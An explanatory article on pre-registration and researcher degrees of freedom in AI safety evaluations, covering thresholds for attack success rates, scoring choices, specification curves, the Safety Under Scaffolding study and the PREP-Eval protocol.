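# Pre-registration and post-hoc categorisation of models in AI safety evaluations

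## What are pre-registration and researcher degrees of freedom?

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a dated document before anyone collects or sees the data. Medical researchers adopted it first, for clinical trials, and psychologists followed in the 2010s. Researchers now also use it for AI experiments, including safety evaluations, which test whether a model behaves harmfully or whether an attacker can make it do so.

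A hypothetical example shows the purpose of pre-registration. An evaluator runs the same attacks against ten language models, five of which have had an extra round of safety training. The attacks succeed against those five in 3, 8, 14, 19 and 22% of runs, and against the other five in 12, 17, 26, 31 and 46%. The evaluator then decides what success rate makes a model "vulnerable". At a threshold of 10%, three of the five specially trained models and all five of the others are vulnerable, so the abstract reports that the training leaves most models open to attack. At 25%, none of the specially trained models and three of the others are vulnerable, so the abstract reports that the training works. Both thresholds are easy to defend. The number or verdict in a paper's abstract is its headline result, and here it depends on a choice the evaluator made after seeing the scores.

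The extra training is a predictor category, because the evaluator knew about it before the test. "Vulnerable" is an outcome category, because it depends on how a model behaved. If the evaluator had moved the line from 10% to 25% after the results were in, five of the ten models would have changed from vulnerable to resistant through post-hoc reclassification.

The percentages are attack success rates, the share of test runs in which an attack achieved its defined goal. Whether it did is decided by what Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the judge, which can be a person, a program that looks for certain words in the response, or another language model. They also warn that the meaning of the rate differs between studies and even within them. Part of the difference lies in the system under test, whose behaviour depends on settings such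 as the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and the temperature (the amount of randomness in the output). It therefore helps to speak of a model endpoint, the specific service that receives the evaluator's prompts, with one version of a model behind one interface and particular settings.

### Choices that look harmless

The evaluator's choice of where to draw the line is a researcher degree of freedom. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the phrase in *False-Positive Psychology* for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found that the cut-off for discarding reaction times as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs was necessarily wrong,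 so any would have been easy to justify.

To show how far this freedom reaches, they set out to demonstrate something impossible, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, and then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group came out almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of .040. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the song had no effect. Psychologists conventionally call anything below .05 statistically significant.) Every statement in that account was true, but the full account, printed later in the same article, had 34 students, a third song, ten more questions and a check for significance after about every tenth participant. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was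 .33.

### The arithmetic of many tests

A null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect to find. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis one time in twenty, so it avoids the error with probability 0.95. Suppose a researcher runs *k* independent tests and every null hypothesis is true. The chance that all of them avoid the error is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, and the chance of at least one false positive is therefore

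1 − 0.95^*k*

which comes to 23% for *k* = 5 and 64% for *k* = 20. An evaluator who compares two groups of models on twenty unrelated measures, when the groups truly differ on none, will more often than not have something to report.

Researchers' choices are seldom independent, because they usually involve the same data. Moving a threshold from 20% to 25% reuses the same runs, and most models stay on the same side of the threshold, so the second test largely repeats the first. This usually makes the risk of a false positive lower than the formula predicts. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 studies in which a researcher had two outcome measures, correlated at .50, and tested each of them and their average. At least one test gave a false positive in 9.5% of the studies, compared with the 14% expected from three independent tests. If the measures were perfectly correlated, the extra tests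 would not add any risk.

False positives become much more common when researchers combine different kinds of choices. In the same simulations, adding ten observations per group when the first twenty did not produce a significant result gave a false-positive rate of 7.7%. Freedom to choose whether and how to control for gender gave 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all of these freedoms with the choice of outcome measure raised the rate to 60.7%.

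The formula shows roughly how quickly the risk grows, but it gives a poor estimate for any actual study because nobody can say what *k* is. Simmons and colleagues rejected the obvious fix, a stricter significance level for each extra test, partly because it is unclear which choices, and how many, contributed to a given finding.

### Why nobody has to cheat

One use of this freedom is p-hacking, which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn define on their blog, Data Colada, as the selective reporting of statistically significant analyses. They think it is inevitable when a researcher hopes for a particular result, the right analysis is ambiguous, and the plan does not settle the ambiguity in advance. Selective reporting is a broader term that also covers leaving out measures, models or entire studies. An unpublished study with a null result is said to be in the file drawer.

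Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, is a fault in how a study is reported. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as though one had held it beforehand. The evaluator of the ten models would be HARKing if, after seeing the results, they wrote in the introduction that the extra training was expected to keep every model below 25%. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe the machine-learning version, in which a team tries various ideas against a benchmark and publishes only the most promising, or chooses the performance metric in the same way.

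All this can sound like an accusation, and many researchers who have run exactly one analysis reasonably feel that it does not apply to them. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, wrote for those researchers. Let *y* be the data, φ the whole set of choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons, and *T* the test statistic that results. They distinguish four procedures:

- *T*(*y*): one test, with no choices to make.
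- *T*(*y*; φ): one test out of many possible ones, with φ registered beforehand.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): one test, but one that would have been different had the data been different.
- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): many tests, of which the researcher reports the best. This is "fishing".

They claim that researchers commonly follow the third procedure, think they are being accused of the fourth, and defend themselves as if they had followed the second. The third procedure still invalidates a p-value, because a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, and the researcher would have made different choices with that data.

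Gelman and Loken use two psychology studies from 2013 as an example. One tested whether fertility affects the colour of clothes women wear, and the other whether it affects how they plan to vote. The first compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The second compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each found a significant effect using its own rule, and neither had pre-registered that rule. Gelman and Loken accept that the first team was not fishing for significance, but argue that if the data had favoured the other rule, the team could have used it and said just as sincerely that it came from the literature.

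The evaluator with ten models may likewise have tried only one line, 25%, because it fell in an obvious gap between the scores. With different scores, the gap, and so the line, would have been somewhere else. But Gelman and Loken grant that multiplicity would not be a big problem where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement error is small. For example, if the specially trained models had all scored under 5% and the others above 60%, any line between 5% and 60% would have given the same result.

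### What a registered plan settles

Registration turns the third procedure into the second. It also lets a reader tell confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixed the hypothesis and the decision rule before seeing the data. The researcher chose an exploratory analysis after seeing data, so it can suggest a hypothesis but cannot test it on those same data. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how language models handle intermediate values in arithmetic, lists the status of each analysis in a table. One registered test required a gain of 8.25 percentage points. The gain was 6.4, and the table records the outcome as "unclear". Without a threshold set in advance, the 6.4-point gain could easily have counted as a success.

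The labels are not yet uniform, and in the same table the standard is stricter than usual. "Pre-registered" applies only to rules frozen in a commit (a saved version in a code repository) before the run. Analyses whose decision rule was in the code before the data were collected, but not in a frozen registration, are labelled "exploratory".

The credibility of a change to a registered plan depends on when it was made. An amendment is a dated change that the researcher records before seeing the data it governs. A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the researcher did. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) has examples of both. Before any confirmatory data existed, the researchers recorded a dated amendment that increased the number of models from five to seven and replaced the main explanatory variable. During the study, they sorted test items by a simple category label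 instead of the planned continuous score cut into quarters, and they disclosed this only in the paper. They give a reason for the switch, but readers have to judge it knowing that it came late.

Some pre-registration records are better evidence than others of when a plan was written. Public registries stamp a plan with a date that its author cannot alter. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) discloses that the researchers wrote their "pre-registered" prediction to a file before collecting the data and stored its timestamp and hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) in their own repository. The hash shows that the file has not changed since it was hashed, but readers have to trust the researchers about the date. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) removes most of that doubt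 by registering a plan for models that did not yet exist.

### From drug trials to machine learning

According to ClinicalTrials.gov's *History, Policies, and Laws*, a 1997 United States law required a public registry for certain drug trials, and the National Library of Medicine opened the site on 29 February 2000. Registration remained largely voluntary until 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its eleven member journals would consider a new trial only if the investigators had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patients. The editors were concerned that trials with unwelcome results tended to go unpublished, which left doctors to judge a treatment by the remaining trials. Each registry entry also had to state the hypothesis and define the primary and secondary outcomes, so readers could check whether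 the published trial matched them.

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules for psychology. Under these rules, authors would list every measure and condition, report results with and without any exclusions, and fix the rule for ending data collection in advance. By 2018, in *False-Positive Citations*, the same three researchers were calling for "especially, the preregistration of analyses". Gelman and Loken were less enthusiastic. They thought preregistration was useful where new data are easy to collect, as in much of psychology, but saw little use for it in their own work on elections and public opinion, where they already knew the data well.

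Chambers (2013), in *Registered Reports*, described a format at the journal *Cortex* in which reviewers would assess the hypotheses, procedures and planned analysis before data collection. If they approved, the journal would accept the article in principle and publish it whatever the results, subject to quality checks and a sensible interpretation. Authors could still add analyses they had thought of later, provided they kept these separate from the planned ones.

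Machine learning borrowed the registered report. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues organised *The pre-registration experiment* (2020), a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, where reviewers assessed papers submitted without any experimental results. They wanted to counter the habit of rewarding whatever beats the previous best score, which leaves negative results unpublished, so other groups repeat the same work. NeurIPS hosted a second workshop, *The pre-registration workshop*, in 2021. Both workshops used "pre-registration" to mean registered reports, which need a pool of willing reviewers, whereas plain pre-registration needs only someone to record the plan's date.

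### Test sets and plans

Machine learning already had a safeguard besides registered plans, the held-out test set. Developers fit candidate models to a training set, use a validation set to choose among them, and then measure the chosen model once on a test set they have not yet used. A model that has only fitted noise in the training data will do badly on the test set.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) show in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that the choice of question can change how well a model appears to perform, even when the test data are handled properly. Their example is predicting how often people will re-post a message on social media. On the same data, a model can be close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a message will get at least ten re-posts, but explain only about 35% of the variation in how many it gets. Few messages ever reach ten re-posts, so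 a model that always answered "no" would also look accurate. A researcher could try both versions during training and publish the first without breaking any rule about test data.

The test set protects against fitting a model to the data, while the registered plan prevents researchers from choosing the question after seeing the results. For the ten models, a fresh batch of attacks would show whether the scores hold up, but not whether the evaluator had set 25% as the threshold for "vulnerable" before running the first batch.

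Hofman and colleagues propose pre-registration in two stages. Before any training, the researcher registers the research question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, the make-up of the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. The choice of model stays open because training and validation are meant for exploring models. Before using the test set, the researcher registers the final model and how it was trained, declares any earlier access to the test data, and lists any changes to the first-stage answers.

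The researchers watched six doctoral students try pre-registration in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with twelve possible outcome variables. Several students committed to a variable or a metric only when pressed. One registered a way of filling in missing values and came to prefer another during training, but kept to the first because of the plan. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that would have invalidated the estimate unless they reported it, even though they had just been told why not to. Six students are too few to show whether pre-registration improves results, but the sessions do show that filling in the form does not ensure that people follow it. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the study, called the scheme "still an honor system" in *Exploring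 pre-registration for predictive modeling*.

Pre-registration can be combined with held-out test data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, developed its methods on one part of the data. It then wrote down each headline claim with its direction, the range in which the test value had to fall, and the wording it would use if the claim failed. It scored the test data only after that, and only once. Nine of the thirteen registered outcomes came out exactly as specified.

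## How much can an evaluator's choices change a safety result?

The evaluator with ten models could choose only where to set the threshold for "vulnerable". A real evaluation involves dozens of choices, and even teams trying to run the same test can make them differently. In late 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre each gave the same model the same set of maths problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how they extracted answers from the model's output and how long they let the output run. David Gringras recounts this in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a blog post about a large study that the episode prompted.

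### From choosing a model to reporting a score

Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists 31 such choices in seven groups: the agent, its scaffolding (the software around the model), the prompt, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. The paper covers behavioural experiments in which language models stand in for human participants, but a safety evaluator faces nearly all the same choices.

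An evaluator first chooses which models and versions to test. If they test six models and report only the three with the clearest results, readers cannot tell that the others were left out. A provider can also change how a model behaves without changing its name, so two evaluators who report results under the same model name may have tested different versions.

Small changes to a prompt's wording, or to the order of its instructions, can produce large differences in the output. Researchers usually refine a prompt while looking at the model's responses, which makes it hard to say where piloting stopped and the test began. Evaluators also choose the sampling settings, mainly the temperature and the random seed, and Vaccaro cites research in which both affected whether a model refused a request. They also set a maximum response length, and a low limit can cut off a response before it reaches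 anything harmful.

Some calls to the model fail, and the evaluator has to decide when to retry them. Retrying after a network error rarely affects the result, but retrying after a refusal gives the attack another chance to succeed. The evaluator also has to decide how to count unusable responses. Suppose 100 runs produce 20 harmful answers, 60 refusals and 20 responses that are blank or garbled. The attack success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the unusable responses as failed attacks and 25% if the evaluator drops them, so this choice can determine whether the model reaches a 25% threshold.

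The scoring rule defines what counts as harmful, for instance any instructions at all or only instructions that would work. If the judge that applies the rule is a language model, its version and its prompt are further choices. Finally, the evaluator chooses how to combine the runs into one number. Suppose an attacker gets five independent attempts, and the evaluator counts the attack as successful if any of them works. A success rate of *p* per attempt then becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, so 3% becomes 14% and 8% becomes 34%. In the earlier example, none of the five specially trained models reached 25% on single attempts, but four of them do when the attacker gets five attempts.

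An evaluator who chooses among three prompts, three temperatures, two retry rules, three ways of handling malformed answers, two judges and two ways of combining runs has 216 possible versions of the same test.

### Why cheap runs invite a search

Vaccaro compares kinds of research by how much another attempt costs and how many defensible options the researcher has. Experiments on people offer many options, but the cost of recruiting and paying participants limits how many researchers try. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard metric leave researchers fewer choices. Experiments on AI agents also offer many options, and trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. Researchers need not report it in the published paper. Vaccaro concludes that searching through configurations can become routine and largely invisible,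 whether or not the researcher intends it. She argues from opportunity and incentive and does not measure how often researchers search.

To show what a search could find, she tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She used every combination of nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 specifications. For each one she computed an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect, positive when estimates move towards it and negative when they move away. In studies of people the index typically falls between 0.3 and 0.6. In her results it ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0.

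A researcher could therefore pick three models from different families, report "consistent evidence" of human-like anchoring, and appear to have checked that the result was robust. Another could just as easily report no anchoring.

The spread overstates the uncertainty facing a careful researcher, because each specification covers one model and one question, and there may be real differences in anchoring between models and between questions. Averaging over all five questions would narrow the range. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

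Safety evaluations vary in how much freedom they give the evaluator. A red team that writes its own attacks chooses almost everything, whereas an evaluator who runs a published benchmark uses its questions and usually its answer key. On Vaccaro's account, the benchmark should be less vulnerable to the evaluator's choices, but the choices that remain can still change scores substantially.

### Six models, four benchmarks, four configurations

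Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, took established benchmarks and changed the conditions around them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The benchmarks were:

- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions that test for social bias. In many of them the right answer is that the passage does not contain enough information.
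- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers include common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test, 500 multiple-choice items in which a user states an opinion and the model can either agree or resist.
- XSTest and OR-Bench combined, 500 prompts of which a well-calibrated model should answer 375 and refuse 125.

Each model answered every item in four deployment configurations. In the direct configuration, it received the question in a single call. In the ReAct scaffold, it reasoned step by step in a loop of up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and could return it for revision. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model broke the task into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls and then combined the results.

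Gringras registered the hypotheses, statistical model, scoring rules and planned robustness checks on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before collecting data. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Gringras analysed all 62,808 responses that the design yields. A heavily revised version from October 2026 includes 60,112 responses, after exclusions.

Map-reduce lowered the overall share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and multi-agent each lowered it by about 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered for treating a difference as practically equivalent to zero. The results for individual benchmarks in the October version vary much more. The table shows the change from direct prompting, in percentage points.

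| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because a large loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA mostly cancel out. The map-reduce figure also depends on benchmark size, since benchmarks with more items count for more. Weighting all four benchmarks equally would reduce the fall from 7.3 points to about 5.2. Averaging over models can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Map-reduce barely changed the pooled sycophancy score, but it lowered Opus's by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

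### The missing answer options

Gringras traced what happened inside the map-reduce scaffold and found that missing answer options, rather than a loss of safety, explain part of the 7.3-point fall. When the model split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, it usually left the options out. Only 8 of 423 recorded worker calls contained any, although some of the questions had none to begin with.

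Gringras then reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five of the models with the options restored to every worker call. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. In the March version, Gringras used a similar range of recoveries to divide the loss into a measurement problem and a "genuine" loss of alignment. Gringras dropped that division in the October version because restoring the options also changed the workers' instructions. Anyone who deploys map-reduce in this form would still get the worse answers, but those answers are weak evidence that the scaffold has undone a model's safety training.

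The finding led to a second study, in which five models answered 220 items both as multiple-choice questions and as open-ended ones. It added two comparison sets, MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and "AI factual recall", a set of factual questions about AI models. These are the shares of safe or correct answers in the October version, with differences that Gringras computed before rounding:

| Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
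|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, scores on the same items were about 5 to 20 points higher without answer options. The gap also varied by model. On sycophancy, removing the options raised Opus's score from 42.1% to 75.0% but GPT-5.2's only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so which of the two ranks as more sycophantic depends on the format.

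Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. In March, Gringras argued that a lenient judge would also have raised the factual-recall score, which barely moved. But the factual-recall comparison used ten items, and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so it cannot rule out a lenient judge. Either way, an evaluator who switches format usually has to switch scoring method as well.

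### Reading the answers

Llama 4 often reasoned at length and mentioned several options before answering. Gringras's program took the last valid answer in each response. In one BBQ condition, this rule gave Llama 4 an accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 76.7% without it. The rule hardly affected the other models, so a different extraction rule would have made Llama 4 look much more biased than its competitors.

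The program could not read 70.5% of Gemini's answers on the sycophancy test, and in March Gringras counted every unreadable answer as sycophantic. All three scaffolds then appeared to reduce sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and all three effects were statistically significant. In the October version, which excludes all of Gemini's sycophancy answers, the multi-agent reduction is still 2.1 points, but the reductions for ReAct and map-reduce shrink to 0.3 and 0.2 points, with intervals that include zero.

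For refusals, Gringras compared two scoring methods on five exploratory findings. One was a classifier that searches for keywords, a common and cheap approach. The other was the registered method, a language-model judge. Four of the five findings would have been different with the keyword classifier:

- The rate at which map-reduce's sub-calls leaked information was 39.3% by keywords and 4.4% according to the judge.
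- DeepSeek's apparent change on borderline requests was −14.2 points by keywords and +3.6 according to the judge.
- A 28.6-point collapse in three-way agreement disappeared.
- A division of the models into three distinct safety types no longer held for borderline requests.

The fifth finding, a fall in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, was similar with both methods (15.3 and 13.7 points). The keyword classifier's main fault was mistaking long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance. Even the number of findings that changed depended on the analysis, because Gringras had reported in March that all five would change.

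### What a specification curve can and cannot catch

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the researcher's choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, set out the method in 2020. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis for every combination, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath showing which options produced each one. If the estimates all lie on the same side of "no effect", none of the listed choices can have created the finding. If they fall on both sides, the grid shows which choice is responsible.

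Gringras's plan listed 29 choices. The primary curve varies three of them: which benchmarks to include (all, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest/OR-Bench), which models to include (all, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek), and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or drop them. This gives 18 specifications. Each produces an odds ratio, which is the odds of a safe response with the scaffold divided by the odds without it. A value below 1 means the scaffold made safe responses less likely.

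For map-reduce, the odds ratio was statistically significant in all 18 specifications, ranging from 0.51 to 0.73 with a median of 0.62. The multi-agent effect was significant in 15 of the 18 and the ReAct effect in 12. A larger exploratory analysis varied nine choices across 384 specifications, 256 of which included map-reduce. Of those 256, the odds ratio was below 1 in 249 and significantly below 1 in 233 (91%).

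These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 18 analyses reuse the same responses and are far from independent. The counts also depend on how the analysis handles repeated questions, a choice that was not included in the curve. The first plot treated all responses as independent, although the same question appears many times. When Gringras corrected this, 13 of the 54 estimates went from non-significant to significant, though their values stayed the same.

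A more serious limit is that every specification analyses responses the models had already given. None varies the prompt, the answer format or how the scaffold passes on a question, so the missing answer options affect all 18. The curve shows convincingly that map-reduce lowered the measured scores, but it doesn't show why. Vaccaro's curve is so much wider largely because most of her choices changed what the models saw, and only the outlier rule was a choice about analysis.

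A specification curve also cannot catch a plain mistake. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras's scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the answer and sometimes picked up the pronoun "I", as in "I can determine that…". One framework tended to elicit long answers and another tended to elicit single letters, so the bug produced a 48-point gap between them. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. The specification curve did not detect the bug, which Gringras found by reading the raw responses.

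### Failed predictions and a mislabelled test

Registration made it hard to hide failed predictions. Gringras had predicted that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA, but the fall that map-reduce caused there was the largest in the study. Gringras also predicted that a critic would make models refuse too often. According to the March version, unnecessary refusals instead fell from 16.1% to 13.9%, though the difference was not significant. Finally, Gringras expected scaffolds to make models choose "unknown" more often on BBQ, but the share rose only from 78.9% to 80.0% with the multi-agent scaffold, which was also not a significant change, and it did not rise with ReAct.

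A registered test can still leave room for argument about whether a prediction succeeded. In a fourth prediction, Gringras expected safety to decline as scaffolds became more complex. The registered trend test was significant, and the March paper counts the prediction as supported. But the scores were 72.8, 72.1, 72.2 and 65.5%, nearly flat until the final drop, and Gringras lists the prediction among the failures in the blog post because the decline was not smooth.

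The sycophancy test had a different problem because its registered items did not measure sycophancy. They came from the self-awareness section of a collection of test questions that Anthropic had generated with a language model, and asked, for example, whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. Such questions test whether a model knows some facts about AI, and they include no user to flatter. After he had begun collecting data, Gringras used an addendum to replace them with 500 items in which a user expresses an opinion. The original items became the "AI factual recall" control.

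This was a post-hoc reclassification of a whole benchmark, from a safety outcome to a non-safety comparison. The case for it is strong, since anyone can see the mismatch by reading the questions, without knowing the scores. But it does affect how strong the benchmark is as evidence when used as a control. In the March version, Gringras used the benchmark's stability to argue that map-reduce harms particular safety properties and not performance in general, and stated that robustness had been the expected result. The original registration cannot have included that expectation, because it treated the items as a test of sycophancy. One registered prediction, that a critic would reduce sycophancy, did succeed, but on the replacement items.

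Gringras also disclosed other deviations in the March version. Gringras added Mistral to the five registered models and allowed up to two rounds of revision by the critic instead of one, and a configuration error halved the registered output limit for scaffolded responses. The registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications in the main curve, but the paper has 18. The registered statistical model failed to converge, so Gringras used a simpler one and reported that the estimates did not depend on the change. In October, Gringras withdrew that claim because, without a fitted version of the registered model, there was nothing to compare the estimates with.

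### From March to October

The most prominent claim to change was about whether a model can have an overall safety score. Gringras used a generalizability coefficient, *G*, which estimates how far differences between models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and other scaffolds. With four of each, the standard formula is

*G* = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/4 + σ²(mb)/4 + σ²(msb)/16]

Here σ²(m) is the variance due to stable differences between models. The other terms measure how much a model's relative position shifts with the scaffold (ms), the benchmark (mb) or the combination of the two (msb). *G* would be close to 1 if the same models scored best under every scaffold and benchmark, and 0 if there were no stable differences between models.

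The March version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* reported *G* = 0.000 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.752). On the project page, Gringras wrote that safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks", and the blog post called separate reporting for each benchmark "a mathematical necessity". The October version reports *G* = 0.251 (interval 0.000 to 0.879). At that value, the three shifting terms together are about three times as large as the stable differences between models.

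The exclusions account for the change, since the data before exclusions still give 0.00. Gemini has no sycophancy scores after the exclusions, so the new calculation leaves it out and compares only five models. Other defensible choices give different values: 0.58 if the sycophancy benchmark is dropped, and 0.37 with a method that can keep Gemini despite its missing scores. The intervals for all these values start at zero and reach at least 0.75. The data could never show that rankings reverse completely, as the interval in the March version already made clear. In October, Gringras concludes only that the study cannot distinguish a useless overall score from a very reliable one. Both versions advise reporting each model and benchmark separately, but the reason is now uncertainty about the overall score instead of proof that the score is worthless.

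The format effect on BBQ changed even more, from 16.2 points in March to 4.8 in October. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, and the multiple-choice score on the 28 questions with a clear answer stayed at 91.1%. The whole change therefore came from the 32 ambiguous questions, where the implied multiple-choice score rose from about 76% to 97%. In March, BBQ had been the paper's most striking example of format dependence.

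Some analyses also lost their confirmatory status. A follow-up experiment tested whether telling a model to check its answers for bias would make it do worse on BBQ. Gringras registered four predictions for it separately, and in March presented the results as a confirmation on fresh items. In the October version, Gringras calls them "descriptive and not confirmatory", because all 600 items were already in the main dataset and the analysis did not apply the registered tests or exclusions. The accuracy losses are still substantial, ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral under the most insistent instructions. The blog post had also described 18 checks on the format study as pre-specified, with no failures. In October, Gringras labels eight of them exploratory, says nothing establishes that their decision rules were pre-registered, and no longer gives a count of passes and failures.

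## What does pre-registering a security evaluation involve?

Gringras registered a plan but still departed from it in several ways. A plan covers only the questions its author anticipated, and a security evaluation has more questions to anticipate than most experiments because the result depends on an attacker as well as a model.

### The six phases of PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a general protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. They modelled it on a standard procedure for data-mining projects and think it most useful to small and medium-sized teams that have no routine of their own. It has six phases:

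1. The evaluators state the purpose of the project and what they will measure, and take stock of their resources, constraints and risks.
2. They choose a method, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
3. They write a project plan, circulate it for comment and register it.
4. They set up the experiment, run pilots, then collect and clean the data.
5. They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and test its assumptions.
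6. They draw conclusions, review how the evaluation went, decide what to do next and file a final report.

Registration is step 3.2 of the protocol. Before it, the evaluators write down the project's goal and its technical objectives, which are easy to confuse. In one worked example, the goal is to find out whether a new face-recognition technique is better than the old one, worse or no different. The objectives are to measure quantities such as sensitivity and specificity for particular groups of people under particular lighting. The evaluators also name the system and its version, state how much uncertainty they will tolerate in the result, and choose the estimator, which is the protocol's term for the main quantity the evaluation will produce. For red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, Carro and colleagues want the estimator to be a level of risk,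 based on how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do. A simple count of problems would be a poor choice because it grows with the time the attackers spend looking.

In step 6.4, which completes the registration, the evaluators write the final report, list and explain every deviation, and file the report alongside the original plan so that readers can compare the two. Carro and colleagues call steps 3.2 and 6.4 the "desirable minimum". Teams that want a more detailed record can use version control to track each change to the whole document.

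The protocol is quite flexible between these two steps. Evaluators run pilots at step 4.1, after registration, and may adjust the protocol if a pilot reveals a problem. They may also adjust the analysis plan at step 5.1, when they first explore the full data. A change recorded after a pilot but before the full run is an amendment. A change at step 5.1 is a deviation, and any analysis that depends on it is exploratory. Carro and colleagues find deviations acceptable as long as the evaluators explain them. An evaluator who changed the threshold for "vulnerable" at step 5.1 would therefore not have broken the protocol, but would have to disclose the change at step 6.4.

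The protocol includes six worked examples, one of which is a red-teaming study of GPT-3. Five are existing studies that Carro and colleagues fitted to the protocol afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical. They show what a completed plan looks like, but we cannot learn from them whether writing one beforehand would have changed the results. Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol for purely exploratory work, very short projects, and routine tests whose methods and criteria are already standard. They consider it most useful when someone else will rely on the result as evidence, as in an audit.

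### What to write down about the models

PREP-Eval covers every kind of AI system, so it gives only general guidance on details that matter a great deal for language models. Vaccaro supplies many of these details in a template for experiments on AI agents.

In the template, the researcher gives the exact identifier of each model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". For a model accessed through a provider's interface, the researcher adds the version of the interface and the date of access. For a model with downloadable weights, the researcher gives a hash of the weights and says whether they have been compressed. The researcher also includes the prompts word for word, with the system prompt and any worked examples, and states the inference budget (how much computation the model may use for each answer) as a maximum number of tokens, a time limit and a limit on retries.

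Researchers then describe their pilots, including how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tried them on, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Testing fifteen prompts before choosing one is acceptable, but readers should know about it because the researchers may have chosen the prompt that produced the expected pattern.

The researcher sets exclusion rules in advance, deciding whether to drop malformed, refused and filtered responses, retry them or count them as a separate category. If a language model scores the answers, the researcher also registers its version, its prompt and how to handle a refusal to score or a disagreement between two judges. For robustness checks, the template requires the researcher to list every model, prompt and setting they will try and to report the results for all of them.

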